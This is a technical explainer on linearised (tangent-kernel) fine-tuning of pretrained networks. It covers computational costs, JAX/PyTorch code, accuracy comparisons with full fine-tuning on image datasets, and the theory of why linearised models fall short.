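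Freezing the lower layers also fixes their output for each training image, so Mu and colleagues note that training can compute it once and reuse it in every later pass. Liu and colleagues extend this to the linearised layers. The values inside these layers come from the pretrained weights, so they also stay the same throughout training, and only the tangents change. Storing these values for every layer and example removes the W·z multiplication, so a forward pass in training needs two matrix multiplications per linearised layer instead of three. This is still about twice the computation of a forward pass through the original network.

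Storing one layer's values takes about 0.8 megabytes per image in a large image transformer that represents a photograph as 197 positions with 1,024 numbers each. That comes to about 4 gigabytes per layer for a training set of 5,000 images, and about a terabyte for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. The stored values cannot be reused if training crops or recolours each photograph differently every time, a common way to reduce overfitting. Liu and colleagues trained without such changes.

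### When to solve the kernel problem instead

With squared loss, an alternative is to compute the tangent kernel K on the training set and solve exactly for its nk unknowns, where n is the number of examples and k the number of categories. This is practical for small problems, but Liu and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for their transformer and used gradient descent. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) analyses the computation required.

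The direct method computes the Jacobian, with one backward pass for each example and category, and then multiplies every pair of rows. With n examples, k categories and m weights, the multiplication takes n²k²m operations, so doubling either the examples or the categories quadruples this number. Gradient descent for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training set) takes only twice as much computation when the examples double, and hardly more when the categories double, since only the final layer grows.

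The table gives rough counts for an image classifier with 25 million weights and 4 billion multiplications per forward pass, about the size of ResNet-50. The counts are based on 50 epochs of training the whole linearised network, with five matrix multiplications per layer, as estimated above.

| Examples | Categories | Multiplications for 50 epochs of training | Multiplications to compute K directly |
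|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The kernel method needs much less computation for a few hundred examples and two categories, but about 250 times as much for 1,000 examples and 100 categories. In the last two rows, K also has 10 billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes.

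The kernel method also gives the exact minimum, whereas 50 epochs of gradient descent may stop well short of it if the condition number is high. Trying another penalty λ or another set of labels takes little extra compute, because K stays the same and only the final solve has to be repeated. After solving for α, one backward pass over the training set gives the displacement Δ = Jᵀα. Predictions then need only a Jacobian-vector product, with no comparison to the training examples.

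Novak and colleagues describe two faster ways to compute K. The first uses the identity Kv = J(Jᵀv), so a backward pass followed by a forward-mode pass multiplies K by any vector v. In the two-weight example with v = 1, the backward pass gives (1, 1) and the forward pass gives 2, which is K. Repeating this for each category and each pair of examples builds the whole matrix, and the computation grows in proportion to k rather than k². The method works best for few examples and many categories.

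The same identity can be used to avoid building K, which saves memory. Iterative solvers such as the conjugate gradient method need only the products of K with vectors, and each product takes one backward and one forward-mode pass over the training set. The number of products rises with the condition number, so training may be slow.

The second method uses the structure of each layer's gradient. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries, but the gradient of one network output with respect to it is the outer product of two lists of 1,000 numbers: the matrix's inputs, and the derivatives of the network output with respect to the matrix's outputs. A fully connected layer's contribution to the kernel for two examples is therefore the inner product of their inputs to that layer times the inner product of their derivatives. In the example, with x = x′ = 1, each of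 the two layers contributes 1 × 1, so the kernel is again 2.

Novak and colleagues call this method structured derivatives. They used it to compute the full 1,000 × 1,000 kernel block for pairs of ImageNet photographs on standard classifiers. The other methods often ran out of memory on this computation. Earlier studies of such networks had reduced the 1,000 outputs to a single number to make the computation feasible. All three methods are in the Neural Tangents package for JAX, which can estimate the number of operations for each and choose the one that needs the fewest.

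### Software

Neither of the two main libraries requires hand-written layer rules. In JAX, the function *jax.jvp* takes a function, a point and a direction, and returns the function's output together with the Jacobian-vector product. Its documentation puts the cost at about three times that of evaluating the function alone, which agrees with the count for a linearised layer. PyTorch's *torch.func.jvp* returns the same pair. PyTorch models normally hold their weights internally, so one first uses PyTorch's *functional_call* to turn the weights into an input that the library can differentiate. The core of the training loop is then a few lines:

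```python
def outputs(weights):
    return functional_call(model, weights, (x,))

out, tangent = jvp(outputs, (theta0,), (delta,))
loss = loss_fn(out + tangent, targets)
loss.backward()
```

Here *theta0* holds the frozen weights and *delta* the trainable displacement, with the same names and shapes. The last line computes the gradient with respect to *delta* only. Erdogan uses essentially this code, with functions from functorch, a library that is now part of PyTorch. The main practical obstacle is that some PyTorch operations have no forward-mode rule. The call then fails with an error naming the operation, and the user has to replace it or write the rule.

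JAX's *jax.linearize* and PyTorch's *torch.func.linearize* also evaluate the network at the pretrained weights θ0, but they store the intermediate results and return a function that computes the product for any displacement. This avoids repeating the work at θ0, but memory use grows with the size of the computation. The PyTorch version currently evaluates the network twice during setup. The stored results apply only to one set of inputs, so *linearize* suits repeated steps on a small training set that fits in memory. For training on a new batch at every step, *jvp* is better.

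## How much accuracy is lost in image classification, and what recovers it?

Most direct comparisons between linearised training and full fine-tuning come from image classification. In the widest one, Achille and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet and then trained it on ten smaller datasets. Some resemble ImageNet, such as Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and MIT-67 (indoor scenes). Others have a different subject, such as chest X-rays, or need finer distinctions, such as between 196 models of car.

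The experiments compare a linear probe, full fine-tuning and two versions of linearised training on each dataset. The plain version is the gradients-as-features method of Mu and colleagues, with the usual cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches). The other version, linear quadratic fine-tuning (LQF), changes the loss, the optimiser and the activation function.

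Plain linearisation was only modestly better than the probe. Its median test error was 47% higher than that of full fine-tuning, compared with 71% higher for the probe and 12% higher for LQF. These increases are relative, so if full fine-tuning had an error of 10%, plain linearisation would have 14.7%, the probe 17.1% and LQF 11.2%.

### The share of the fine-tuning gain recovered

A more informative measure is how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning a linearised model keeps:

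share recovered = (linearised accuracy − probe accuracy) / (full fine-tuning accuracy − probe accuracy)

We can measure a linearised model by the share it recovers of fine-tuning's gain over a probe. A share of 0% means that it is no better than the probe, and 100% means that it matches full fine-tuning. On Stanford Cars, the probe misclassifies 47.3% of test images and full fine-tuning 9.6%, a gain of 37.7 points. Plain linearisation misclassifies 39.4%, recovering 7.9 points, or 21% of the gain. LQF misclassifies 27.1%, recovering 20.2 points, or 54%.

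The table gives the test errors, in percent, from Achille and colleagues' main comparison, and the shares calculated from them. The last five datasets are ordered by distance from ImageNet, nearest first.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Plain linearisation | LQF | Full fine-tuning | Share, plain | Share, LQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 19% | 75% |
| Chest X-rays | 11.2 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 26% | 62% |
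| Malaria cells | 6.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 50% | 72% |
| MIT-67 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 32% | 95% |
| Oxford Pets | 7.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 30% | 80% |
| Stanford Dogs | 9.9 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 13.8 | – | – |
| Oxford Flowers | 13.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5% | 100% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 29.2 | 28.4 | 24.0 | 19.6 | 8% | 54% |
| Aircraft | 54.2 | 48.4 | 34.5 | 14.5 | 15% | 50% |
| Stanford Cars | 47.3 | 39.4 | 27.1 | 9.6 | 21% | 54% |

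The median of 12% for LQF falls between two groups of datasets. On five datasets its error was at most 3% above that of full fine-tuning, and on the other five it was at least 22% above. On Stanford Cars it was almost three times as high.

The share is unreliable when fine-tuning gains little over the probe. On Oxford Pets the gain is one point, so a change of 0.2 points in LQF's error would move its share by 20 points. On Stanford Dogs the share has no meaning, because the probe beats full fine-tuning. That dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, so the pretrained features already separate the breeds.

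### The gradients help only if the network is pretrained

Mu and colleagues tested whether the gain over a probe comes from pretraining or just from having more parameters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's small photographs without labels and used it to classify the same photographs. A probe scored 62.9%, and adding the gradients of the top convolutional layer raised accuracy to 70.5%. When they computed those gradients from random weights instead, accuracy was 62.8%, so the extra parameters alone did not help.

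Fine-tuning the same single layer gave 71.8%, so the share recovered was 86%. Training the top three convolutional layers raised accuracy to 74.3% with fine-tuning but only to 71.4% with the linearised model, so the share recovered fell to 74%.

The type of pretraining also mattered. When the network was pretrained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from ImageNet photographs, the linearised model recovered 39% of the gain on VOC07 and 33% on COCO2014, two datasets of everyday scenes. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet's labels, the linearised model beat fine-tuning on both. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the pretraining task resembles the new one.

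In these experiments, however, fine-tuning changed only the last block of layers, as did linearised training. On COCO2014, fine-tuning improved on the probe by less than half a point. Beating this form of fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence than beating a network in which every weight can change.

### Squared loss

LQF makes three changes to plain linearisation, and the change of loss has the largest effect. A linearised model's output includes the product J(x)Δ, a sum over tens of millions of weights that can easily become very large. In full fine-tuning, normalisation layers partly protect against this by rescaling intermediate results as the weights change, but a linearised model keeps the pretrained network's scaling.

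Large scores are a problem for cross-entropy because they saturate the softmax. An example whose correct category leads by 20 has almost no further influence on training, since the predicted probability of the alternative is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the wrong category leads by 20, the slope of the loss is close to its maximum of 1, and it is still close to 1 when the lead has shrunk to 10. Achille and colleagues found that training became unstable when scores were this large and that only the last layer's features trained effectively.

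Squared loss has no such plateau, and it keeps the scores bounded by pulling them back towards fixed targets. Achille and colleagues set the target to 15 for the correct category and zero for the others. With the factor ½ used earlier, a score of 40 for the correct category gives a slope of 25 back towards the target.

### Preconditioning

With squared loss, a linearised model keeps the condition number it has at the pretrained weights, whereas full fine-tuning can lower it. Achille and colleagues measured a condition number of 1,482 at the pretrained weights and 180 after full fine-tuning.

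With a step size of one over the largest curvature, each step of plain gradient descent reduces the error along the flattest direction by a fraction equal to one over the condition number. After 1,000 steps, about 51% of that error remains if the condition number is 1,482, and 0.4% if it is 180. Momentum speeds up convergence in both cases, but the difference remains large.

Preconditioning multiplies each gradient by a matrix that evens out the curvatures. The ideal choice is the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix, which would take a linearised model to its minimum in one step. That matrix is far too large to compute, so LQF uses an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC combines two matrices with a million entries each, one built from the layer's inputs and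 the other from the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs.

K-FAC has to keep updating these matrices during full fine-tuning because the curvature changes, but it can compute them once for a linearised model. Preconditioning also makes the learning rate easier to choose. Across the six datasets tested, the best effective learning rate, which accounts for batch size and momentum, stayed within a narrow range for LQF but varied by orders of magnitude for full fine-tuning.

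That sensitivity is also a reason to treat the table's full fine-tuning results with some caution. Achille and colleagues tried only two learning rates for them, 0.01 and 0.001, so a wider search might have lowered some of the errors and therefore LQF's shares.

LQF works well without K-FAC. Replacing K-FAC with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, cut LQF's error from 27.1% to 24.0% on Stanford Cars and from 34.5% to 33.1% on Aircraft. Adam did at least as well as K-FAC on nine of the ten datasets, though Achille and colleagues searched more settings for it. Adam also improved plain linearisation on some datasets. On chest X-rays it cut the error from 9.5% to 6.1%, below the 6.6% of LQF with Adam, so poor optimisation caused much of the apparent loss of accuracy from linearising on that dataset.

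### Leaky ReLU

The third change replaces ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. A weight that feeds an inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero for that input. If the ReLU is inactive for every training image, the weight's column in the Jacobian is all zeros, so linearised training can never use it.

In the two-weight network with a ReLU between its layers, the linearised prediction at x = −1 was zero for every displacement. With a Leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1, the starting output is −0.1, and the displacement (0.1, 0.1) changes the prediction to −0.12. Training can therefore adjust the prediction for that input. Leaky ReLU also bends less sharply at zero, which makes the first-order expansion more accurate there.

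Changing the activation function takes little work. Achille and colleagues swapped it in a pretrained network, then trained the network on ImageNet for one more epoch. They found that the network still transferred well without the extra epoch.

### What each change contributes

To measure how much each change contributed, Achille and colleagues removed them one at a time. Going back to cross-entropy raised the error most, and removing K-FAC also raised it considerably. Gradient descent without K-FAC's preconditioning would in principle reach the same minimum, so the higher error indicates that those runs stopped before reaching it. Going back to ReLU raised the error on most datasets, but by less. No single change was enough to bring the error close to that of full fine-tuning.

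The *Supplementary Material for LQF* repeats the ablation for the experiment in which training photographs arrived in stages. All three changes helped, but their effects were small compared with the difference between convex and non-convex training.

Some of LQF's advantage comes from training the final layer better, not from linearising the layers below. When Achille and colleagues applied the same three changes to the linear probe, its median error was 42% above that of full fine-tuning, slightly better than plain linearisation of the whole network. On Stanford Cars, the changes reduced the probe's error from 47.3% to 39.2%, which accounts for 8.1 of the 20.2 percentage points that LQF gains over the ordinary probe.

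With the improved probe as the baseline, LQF recovers 41% of the fine-tuning gain on Stanford Cars instead of 54%, and 32% on Aircraft instead of 50%. The share on CUB-200 stays at 54% because the changes hardly helped the probe there. These shares can therefore be meaningfully compared between studies only if the probes are equally well trained.

### Solving the kernel problem exactly

Kernel regression uses squared loss and solves for the minimum directly, so it gives an independent check on the role of the loss and the optimiser. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed tangent kernels for residual networks pretrained on ImageNet, with ordinary ReLUs and a randomly reset final layer. The table gives their test errors, in percent, and the share recovered.

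| Dataset | Network | Linear regression on last-layer features | Tangent kernel regression | Full fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 66% |
| Food-101 | ResNet-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 | 67% |

The kernel model came within 6 points of full fine-tuning on every dataset, and recovered between two thirds and five sixths of the gain. Plain linearisation did much worse for Achille and colleagues. On the flowers dataset, which both studies used with the same architecture, it recovered 5% of the gain, compared with 66% for kernel regression. The baselines differ, partly because Achille and colleagues trained on only 1,020 flower images and left out the validation set. Even so, the results agree with the ablation that a squared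 loss and an accurate solution recover much of the accuracy lost by plain linearisation.

Wei and colleagues kept the computation feasible with an approximation. The full kernel for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten categories has 500,000 rows and takes up a terabyte at four bytes per entry. With a random final layer, the gradients of different categories' scores have an expected similarity of zero, and the expected similarity between gradients of the same category's score doesn't depend on the category. A single 10-gigabyte kernel with 50,000 rows can therefore serve all ten categories.

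Kernels from pretrained networks generalise better than kernels from random ones because the correct labels lie mostly along the pretrained kernel's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Training learns these directions first, so the model needs fewer examples. Wei and colleagues found that this alignment outweighed the pretrained kernels' less favourable eigenvalues.

Because the model is linear, a classical formula called generalised cross-validation can also estimate its test error from the training set alone. The penalty leaves a fraction λ/(κ + λ) of the error along each pattern, and the formula divides the squared training error by the square of the average fraction. For the earlier pair of similar images, the fractions are 5% and 50%, the average is 27.5%, and the estimated test error is about 13 times the training error. The estimates were accurate across many dataset sizes and penalties,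 so one can choose the penalty without setting data aside.

### Bilinear pooling and small training sets

On the fine-grained tasks, changing the architecture recovered more accuracy than any further change to the training. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a list of features for each region of the image, and the network normally averages these lists before the final layer. Bilinear pooling instead computes the covariance matrix of the features across regions and takes its square root. This retains information about which features occur together, which helps distinguish categories that differ in small details.

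| Test error (%) | LQF | LQF with bilinear pooling | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with bilinear pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 24.0 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 17.0 |
| Aircraft | 34.5 | 29.2 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 27.1 | 16.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

Bilinear pooling cut LQF's error on Stanford Cars by 10.8 points, while full fine-tuning gained half a point. A network that can adapt its features apparently has less need for richer ones at the start. On CUB-200 the linearised model came within 0.1 points of full fine-tuning with the same pooling, but on Aircraft it was still almost 14 points behind. (The original table also has a column for plain linearisation, but its numbers, 29.2, 54.2 and 47.3, are those of the linear probe.)

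LQF did best when training data was scarce. With only a few images per category, it usually beat full fine-tuning on every dataset except Aircraft. Achille and colleagues argue that a flexible network can memorise a small training set by fitting accidental patterns, while a linear model has a strong built-in bias towards solutions near the pretrained network.

Part of the linearised model's advantage may come from its squared loss rather than from linearising. The full fine-tuning baseline used cross-entropy, and Achille and colleagues found separately that squared loss also tends to improve full fine-tuning when there are few images per category. Comparing the two methods with the same loss would show how much of the advantage remains.

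### Distance from the pretraining task

Achille and colleagues expected LQF to do worse on tasks far from ImageNet, because a first-order expansion is accurate only near the pretrained point. The accuracy gap grows with distance, as they expected. LQF beat full fine-tuning by 1.4 points on Stanford Dogs and matched it on Oxford Flowers, but was worse by 4.4 points on CUB-200, 20 on Aircraft and 17.5 on Stanford Cars.

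LQF recovers a similar share of the fine-tuning gain, 50–54%, on all three of the farthest datasets. Its gap to fine-tuning is wider on cars and aircraft mainly because fine-tuning improves accuracy more there. The pretrained features separate bird species far better than they separate aircraft variants.

Linearising can work even when the subject matter differs from that of the pretraining images. LQF recovered 62% of the gain on chest X-rays and 72% on malaria cells, though neither looks like ImageNet photographs. Both tasks have only two categories, whereas the car and aircraft datasets each have 100 or more categories that differ in small details.

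At the other extreme, the network has already learned the task. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) tested kernel regression with a pretrained ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories. The regression matched the original network's accuracy with relatively few training images.

### Linearised transformers

Liu and colleagues reported nearly the same accuracy from linearised and ordinary training for ViT-L/16, a 24-block image transformer pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories and then on the standard version. They trained the final layer together with either the last seven blocks or only the last block. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with the datasets again in order of distance from ImageNet.

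| Dataset | Linear probe | Linearised, 7 blocks | Fine-tuned, 7 blocks | Linearised, 1 block | Fine-tuned, 1 block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| MIT-67 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 88.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 94.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 90.7 | 91.6 | 84.8 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| CUB-200 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| Aircraft | 58.2 | 60.5 | 77.7 | 62.2 | 69.9 |
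| Stanford Cars | 57.4 | 71.3 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 67.3 |
| Average | 81.6 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.0 |

Three adjustments helped the linearised model. The first is a rescaled squared loss. For an example whose correct category is y, with scores z for k categories, it is

(1/k)·[c(z_y − T)² + Σ_{i≠y} z_i²]

Here T is the target score for the correct category, which Liu and colleagues set to 15, and c gives that category extra weight. Without the extra weight, each image in a task with 196 categories has 195 scores to keep near zero and only one to raise. Rescaled squared loss beat ordinary squared loss by 9.0 points on average and cross-entropy by 1.5.

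The target value T may matter less than the weight c. In the closed-form solution for squared loss, the displacement is proportional to the targets minus the starting outputs. If the starting outputs are zero, raising every target from 1 to 15 multiplies all scores by 15, so the predictions don't change. T can affect accuracy only if the starting outputs aren't zero or if the optimiser takes steps that don't grow with the gradient, as Adam does.

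The best loss also depends on how far the weights can move. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues capped the length of the displacement and set T to 5. With a cap of 1, rescaled squared loss scored 52.1% on Stanford Cars and cross-entropy scored 37.6%. Raising the cap to 10 left rescaled squared loss at 52.1% but raised cross-entropy to 57.5%.

The second adjustment is to give the last attention block new random weights before linearising. The top of a pretrained network is most specialised for its original categories. Full fine-tuning can undo that specialisation, but a linearised model keeps the gradients it started with. Resetting the block raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues write that the original weights were marginally better on the datasets closest to ImageNet, though their list of best settings uses the reset block even for Caltech-256 and MIT-67.

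The third adjustment resets and linearises the class token in the last block. This token is an extra input position that collects information from the whole image for the final layer. The adjustment added 0.8 points on Aircraft and 3.1 on Stanford Cars.

### Is the transformer result really parity?

With seven blocks, the linearised model averaged 84.5%, one point below fine-tuning's 85.5%. It was more accurate than fine-tuning by 1.7 to 6.8 points on the five datasets nearest to ImageNet, but less accurate by 4.3 points on Stanford Cars and 17.2 on Aircraft, where it recovered only 12% of the fine-tuning gain.

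The wins on the near datasets are weak evidence about linearising, because the linear probe and one-block fine-tuning also beat seven-block fine-tuning on all five. A network with more trainable layers can represent everything that one with fewer can, so the lower accuracy of seven-block fine-tuning suggests overfitting or poor training settings.

Liu and colleagues trained without randomly altered images and tried only two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0001. Seven-block fine-tuning did best with the smaller rate on every dataset, so an even smaller rate might have done better. They also never fine-tuned all 24 blocks, so the comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning in the strict sense.

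Achille and colleagues' earlier results suggest that the baseline could have been much stronger. Their fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, a smaller network than the seven-block transformer, reached 90.4% on Stanford Cars and 85.5% on Aircraft, while the transformer reached 75.6% and 77.7%.

The linearised ResNet-50 also beat the linearised transformer on Stanford Cars, where it reached 72.9%, and on Aircraft, where it reached 65.5%. Liu and colleagues report that their linearised transformer beat the linearised ResNet-50 by 7.3 points on average, but that comparison covers only Caltech-256, MIT-67 and Oxford Pets.

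The linearised transformer's accuracy depended heavily on the type of pretraining. On MIT-67 it scored 75.4% after pretraining to fill in masked parts of images, 89.3% after pretraining on ImageNet's labels, and 91.8% after pretraining on image–text pairs followed by ImageNet's labels. There are no fine-tuning results for the first and third, so the share of lost accuracy recovered is unknown.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

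More recent studies mostly use CLIP models, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning was consistently the most accurate method on individual tasks, but that its lead over linearised training shrank as the models grew. It attributes this to larger models having more spare parameters and so staying closer to kernel behaviour.

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, trained three CLIP models on the same eight classification tasks as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. They mainly studied how to combine models, but their results can also be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost by linearising. They report the combined model's accuracy, and also that accuracy as a fraction of what the separate models score on their own tasks. Dividing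 the first figure by the second gives the approximate accuracy of the separate linearised models.

| CLIP model | Full fine-tuning, average accuracy | Linearised training, estimated average accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 90.9% | 88% | 3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4% | 90% | 2 |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 93.8% | 93% | 1 |

The estimate is slightly generous, because the same division applied to the best combined models from full fine-tuning gives averages about half a point above the true ones. The real gaps may therefore be about half a point larger. The trend agrees with the 2025 result. The share recovered can't be calculated without a linear probe for comparison. An average over eight tasks can also hide a large loss on one, as it did on Aircraft.

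Accuracy still falls when fewer parameters are linearised. *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2023) applied the expansion to LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. On individual tasks with CLIP's ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning was the most accurate, followed by ordinary LoRA and then linearised LoRA.

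All these CLIP models belong to a generation first released in 2021, and there are few direct comparisons on newer image models. In November 2026, *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* still cited the 2022 results of Wei and colleagues as its evidence that tangent kernels at pretrained weights work for images.

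## Why does a linearised network fall short of full fine-tuning?

A linearised model is a first-order expansion of the network, so it drops part of the network's output, known as the remainder. It also keeps its pretrained features whatever the new task's labels are, while full fine-tuning can change the features.

Both differences come from the network's second derivatives with respect to its weights. For a single output, collect these derivatives at θ0 in a matrix H(x). Then

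f(x; θ0 + Δ) = f(x; θ0) + J(x)Δ + ½ΔᵀH(x)Δ + higher-order terms

and the Jacobian at the new weights is J(x) + ΔᵀH(x) + higher-order terms. If every derivative beyond the first were zero, there would be no remainder and the features would never change. In the network a·b·x, H(x) has zeros on its diagonal and x in the other two places, so ½ΔᵀH(x)Δ equals ΔaΔb·x, the term that linearising dropped. The Jacobian moves from (x, x) to ((1 + Δb)x, (1 + Δa)x).

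Linearising a network after fine-tuning keeps the same weight change, so any loss in accuracy comes from the remainder, the higher-order terms that linearisation drops. When a network is linearised before training and falls short, the cause is the fixed features or incomplete optimisation. In the CLIP experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, only linearising after fine-tuning lost much accuracy, so the remainder was large but the fixed features were good enough for most of the tasks.

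### How fast the remainder grows

Doubling a small displacement roughly quadruples the remainder. At x = 1 in the example, the remainder is 0.01 for the displacement (0.1, 0.1) and 0.04 for (0.2, 0.2). Deeper networks also have cubic and higher terms. For f(x) = a·b·c·x at x = 1, moving all three weights from 1 to 2 gives a first-order change of 3 and a remainder of 4.

Bartlett and colleagues give a condition that keeps a network close to its linearisation throughout training, for squared loss and very small gradient steps:

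L·‖Y − f0‖ < σ²/4

Here ‖Y − f0‖ is the size of the initial error on the training set, and σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel K on that set. L limits how much the Jacobian can change when the weights move by one unit. If the condition holds, the training error falls to zero and the weights move by at most 2‖Y − f0‖/σ. The trained network and the trained linearised model then differ on new data by at most a constant times ‖Y − f0‖².

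In the two-weight example, L is 1 and σ² is 2, so the starting error must be below 0.5. A target of 1.2 meets this condition, but a target of 3 does not. The limits are loose, since for the target of 1.2 the theorem allows a gap of about 3.7 between the two trained models, though both reach the target exactly.

More training data makes the condition harder to meet, because an extra example can never reduce L or ‖Y − f0‖, or raise σ. For a two-layer network with random weights and the usual scaling, Bartlett and colleagues find that the number of weights must be much larger than the square of the number of examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that square is 2.5 billion. Width alone doesn't guarantee kernel behaviour. If the network's output is a plain average over its neurons, the weights move substantially and the kernel changes even at infinite width.

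Sometimes no amount of data helps. Take a single neuron that squares its input, f(x) = (w·x)². Moving w by Δ gives

(w·x)² + 2(w·x)(Δ·x) + (Δ·x)²

and linearising drops the last term. For any input with w·x = 0, the linearised output is zero for every displacement, while the real neuron outputs (Δ·x)². If a neuron with moved weights generated the correct answers, the linearised model can't match them on such inputs.

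Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, study a larger version of this problem. Their base model is a two-layer network, and the correct answers come from the same network after a rank-one change to its first-layer weights, the simplest change LoRA can make. They note that when the change is about as large as the weights, linearising around the base model leaves a fixed error. They prove that gradient descent on the real network can reach any desired accuracy in a number of steps proportional to the input dimension. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a change that is orthogonal to all the pretrained neurons' weights. It also assumes that only the direction of the change is trained, while each neuron's share of the change stays fixed at a random guess.

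### The same images with different labels

Linearised training favours functions that need only a small change to the pretrained weights. The kernel K determines which functions these are, and K depends on the pretrained weights and the images but not on the labels.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the effect of the labels by comparing networks with their linearisations on several binary classification tasks. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a small convolutional network called LeNet, and ResNet-18. They linearised each network around its random starting weights, so the results apply only indirectly to pretrained networks.

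Two of the tasks keep CIFAR-10's photographs and change only the labels. CIFAR2 puts the first five categories in one class and the remaining five in the other. The second task labels each photograph by the sign of one eigenfunction of the tangent kernel, computed from all 60,000 photographs. Eigenfunctions extend the kernel's eigenvectors from the training set to every possible input. Choosing eigenfunctions with smaller and smaller eigenvalues gives tasks that are increasingly hard for the linearised model.

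A third set of tasks uses synthetic inputs, where the label depends on a single direction in pixel space and every other direction contains noise.

| Labels | More accurate model |
|---|---|
| CIFAR2 | The network, mainly with large training sets |
| Sign of a kernel eigenfunction | The linearised model, by a wide margin |
| One direction in pixel space | The network, by a wide margin |

The same tasks were still harder for both kinds of model. On the eigenfunction tasks, both became less accurate as the eigenvalue fell, and training the networks took more steps and moved their weights further. On the pixel-direction tasks, a formula based on the kernel predicted which directions convolutional networks would learn well. The kernel can therefore rank tasks by difficulty even when it predicts accuracy badly.

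The linearised model's wins show that networks don't always beat their linearisations, but they are weak evidence about natural tasks because the labels are signs of functions chosen to be easy for the kernel to express. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, the accuracy curves of LeNet and its linearisation crossed near the 500th eigenfunction, so which model did better varied even within one series of tasks.

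The networks may outperform the linearised models on CIFAR2 partly because the linearised models converge slowly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose the training settings to suit the networks and used the same settings for the linearised models. But the networks were still well ahead when training was doubled to 200 epochs.

On CIFAR2, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate with small training sets, but the networks pulled ahead as the sets grew. The weights also moved further from their starting point with more data, as expected if each new example makes kernel behaviour harder to maintain. Achille and colleagues similarly found that linearised image classifiers do best with few images per category.

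### How training rotates the kernel

In full training the Jacobian changes, which changes the kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured this by projecting the vector of correct CIFAR2 labels onto the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors and dividing the projection's length by the original length. A high value means that the labels lie along patterns that a model with this kernel learns quickly. With 12,000 training images, random labels would score about 6%.

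| | Fully connected | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels along the top 50 eigenvectors, before training | 26.0% | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| Labels along the top 50 eigenvectors, after training | 63.6% | 83.0% | 96.7% |
| Test accuracy of the trained network | 67.6% | 75.0% | 81.4% |

The networks whose kernels changed most were also the most accurate, but the comparison covers only three architectures, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't establish that the kernel change caused the higher accuracy.

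Training mainly increases the kernel's alignment with the target function. The alignment of a function f with the kernel K is the average of f(x)K(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet to predict the 500th eigenfunction and compared the alignment of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions before and after training. All of the alignments rose because the Jacobian grew, but that of the 500th rose far more than any other, and the rest barely changed relative to one another. They describe this as a rotation of the kernel along a single axis, towards the target.

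Putting two copies of the product network side by side shows how rotation happens:

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

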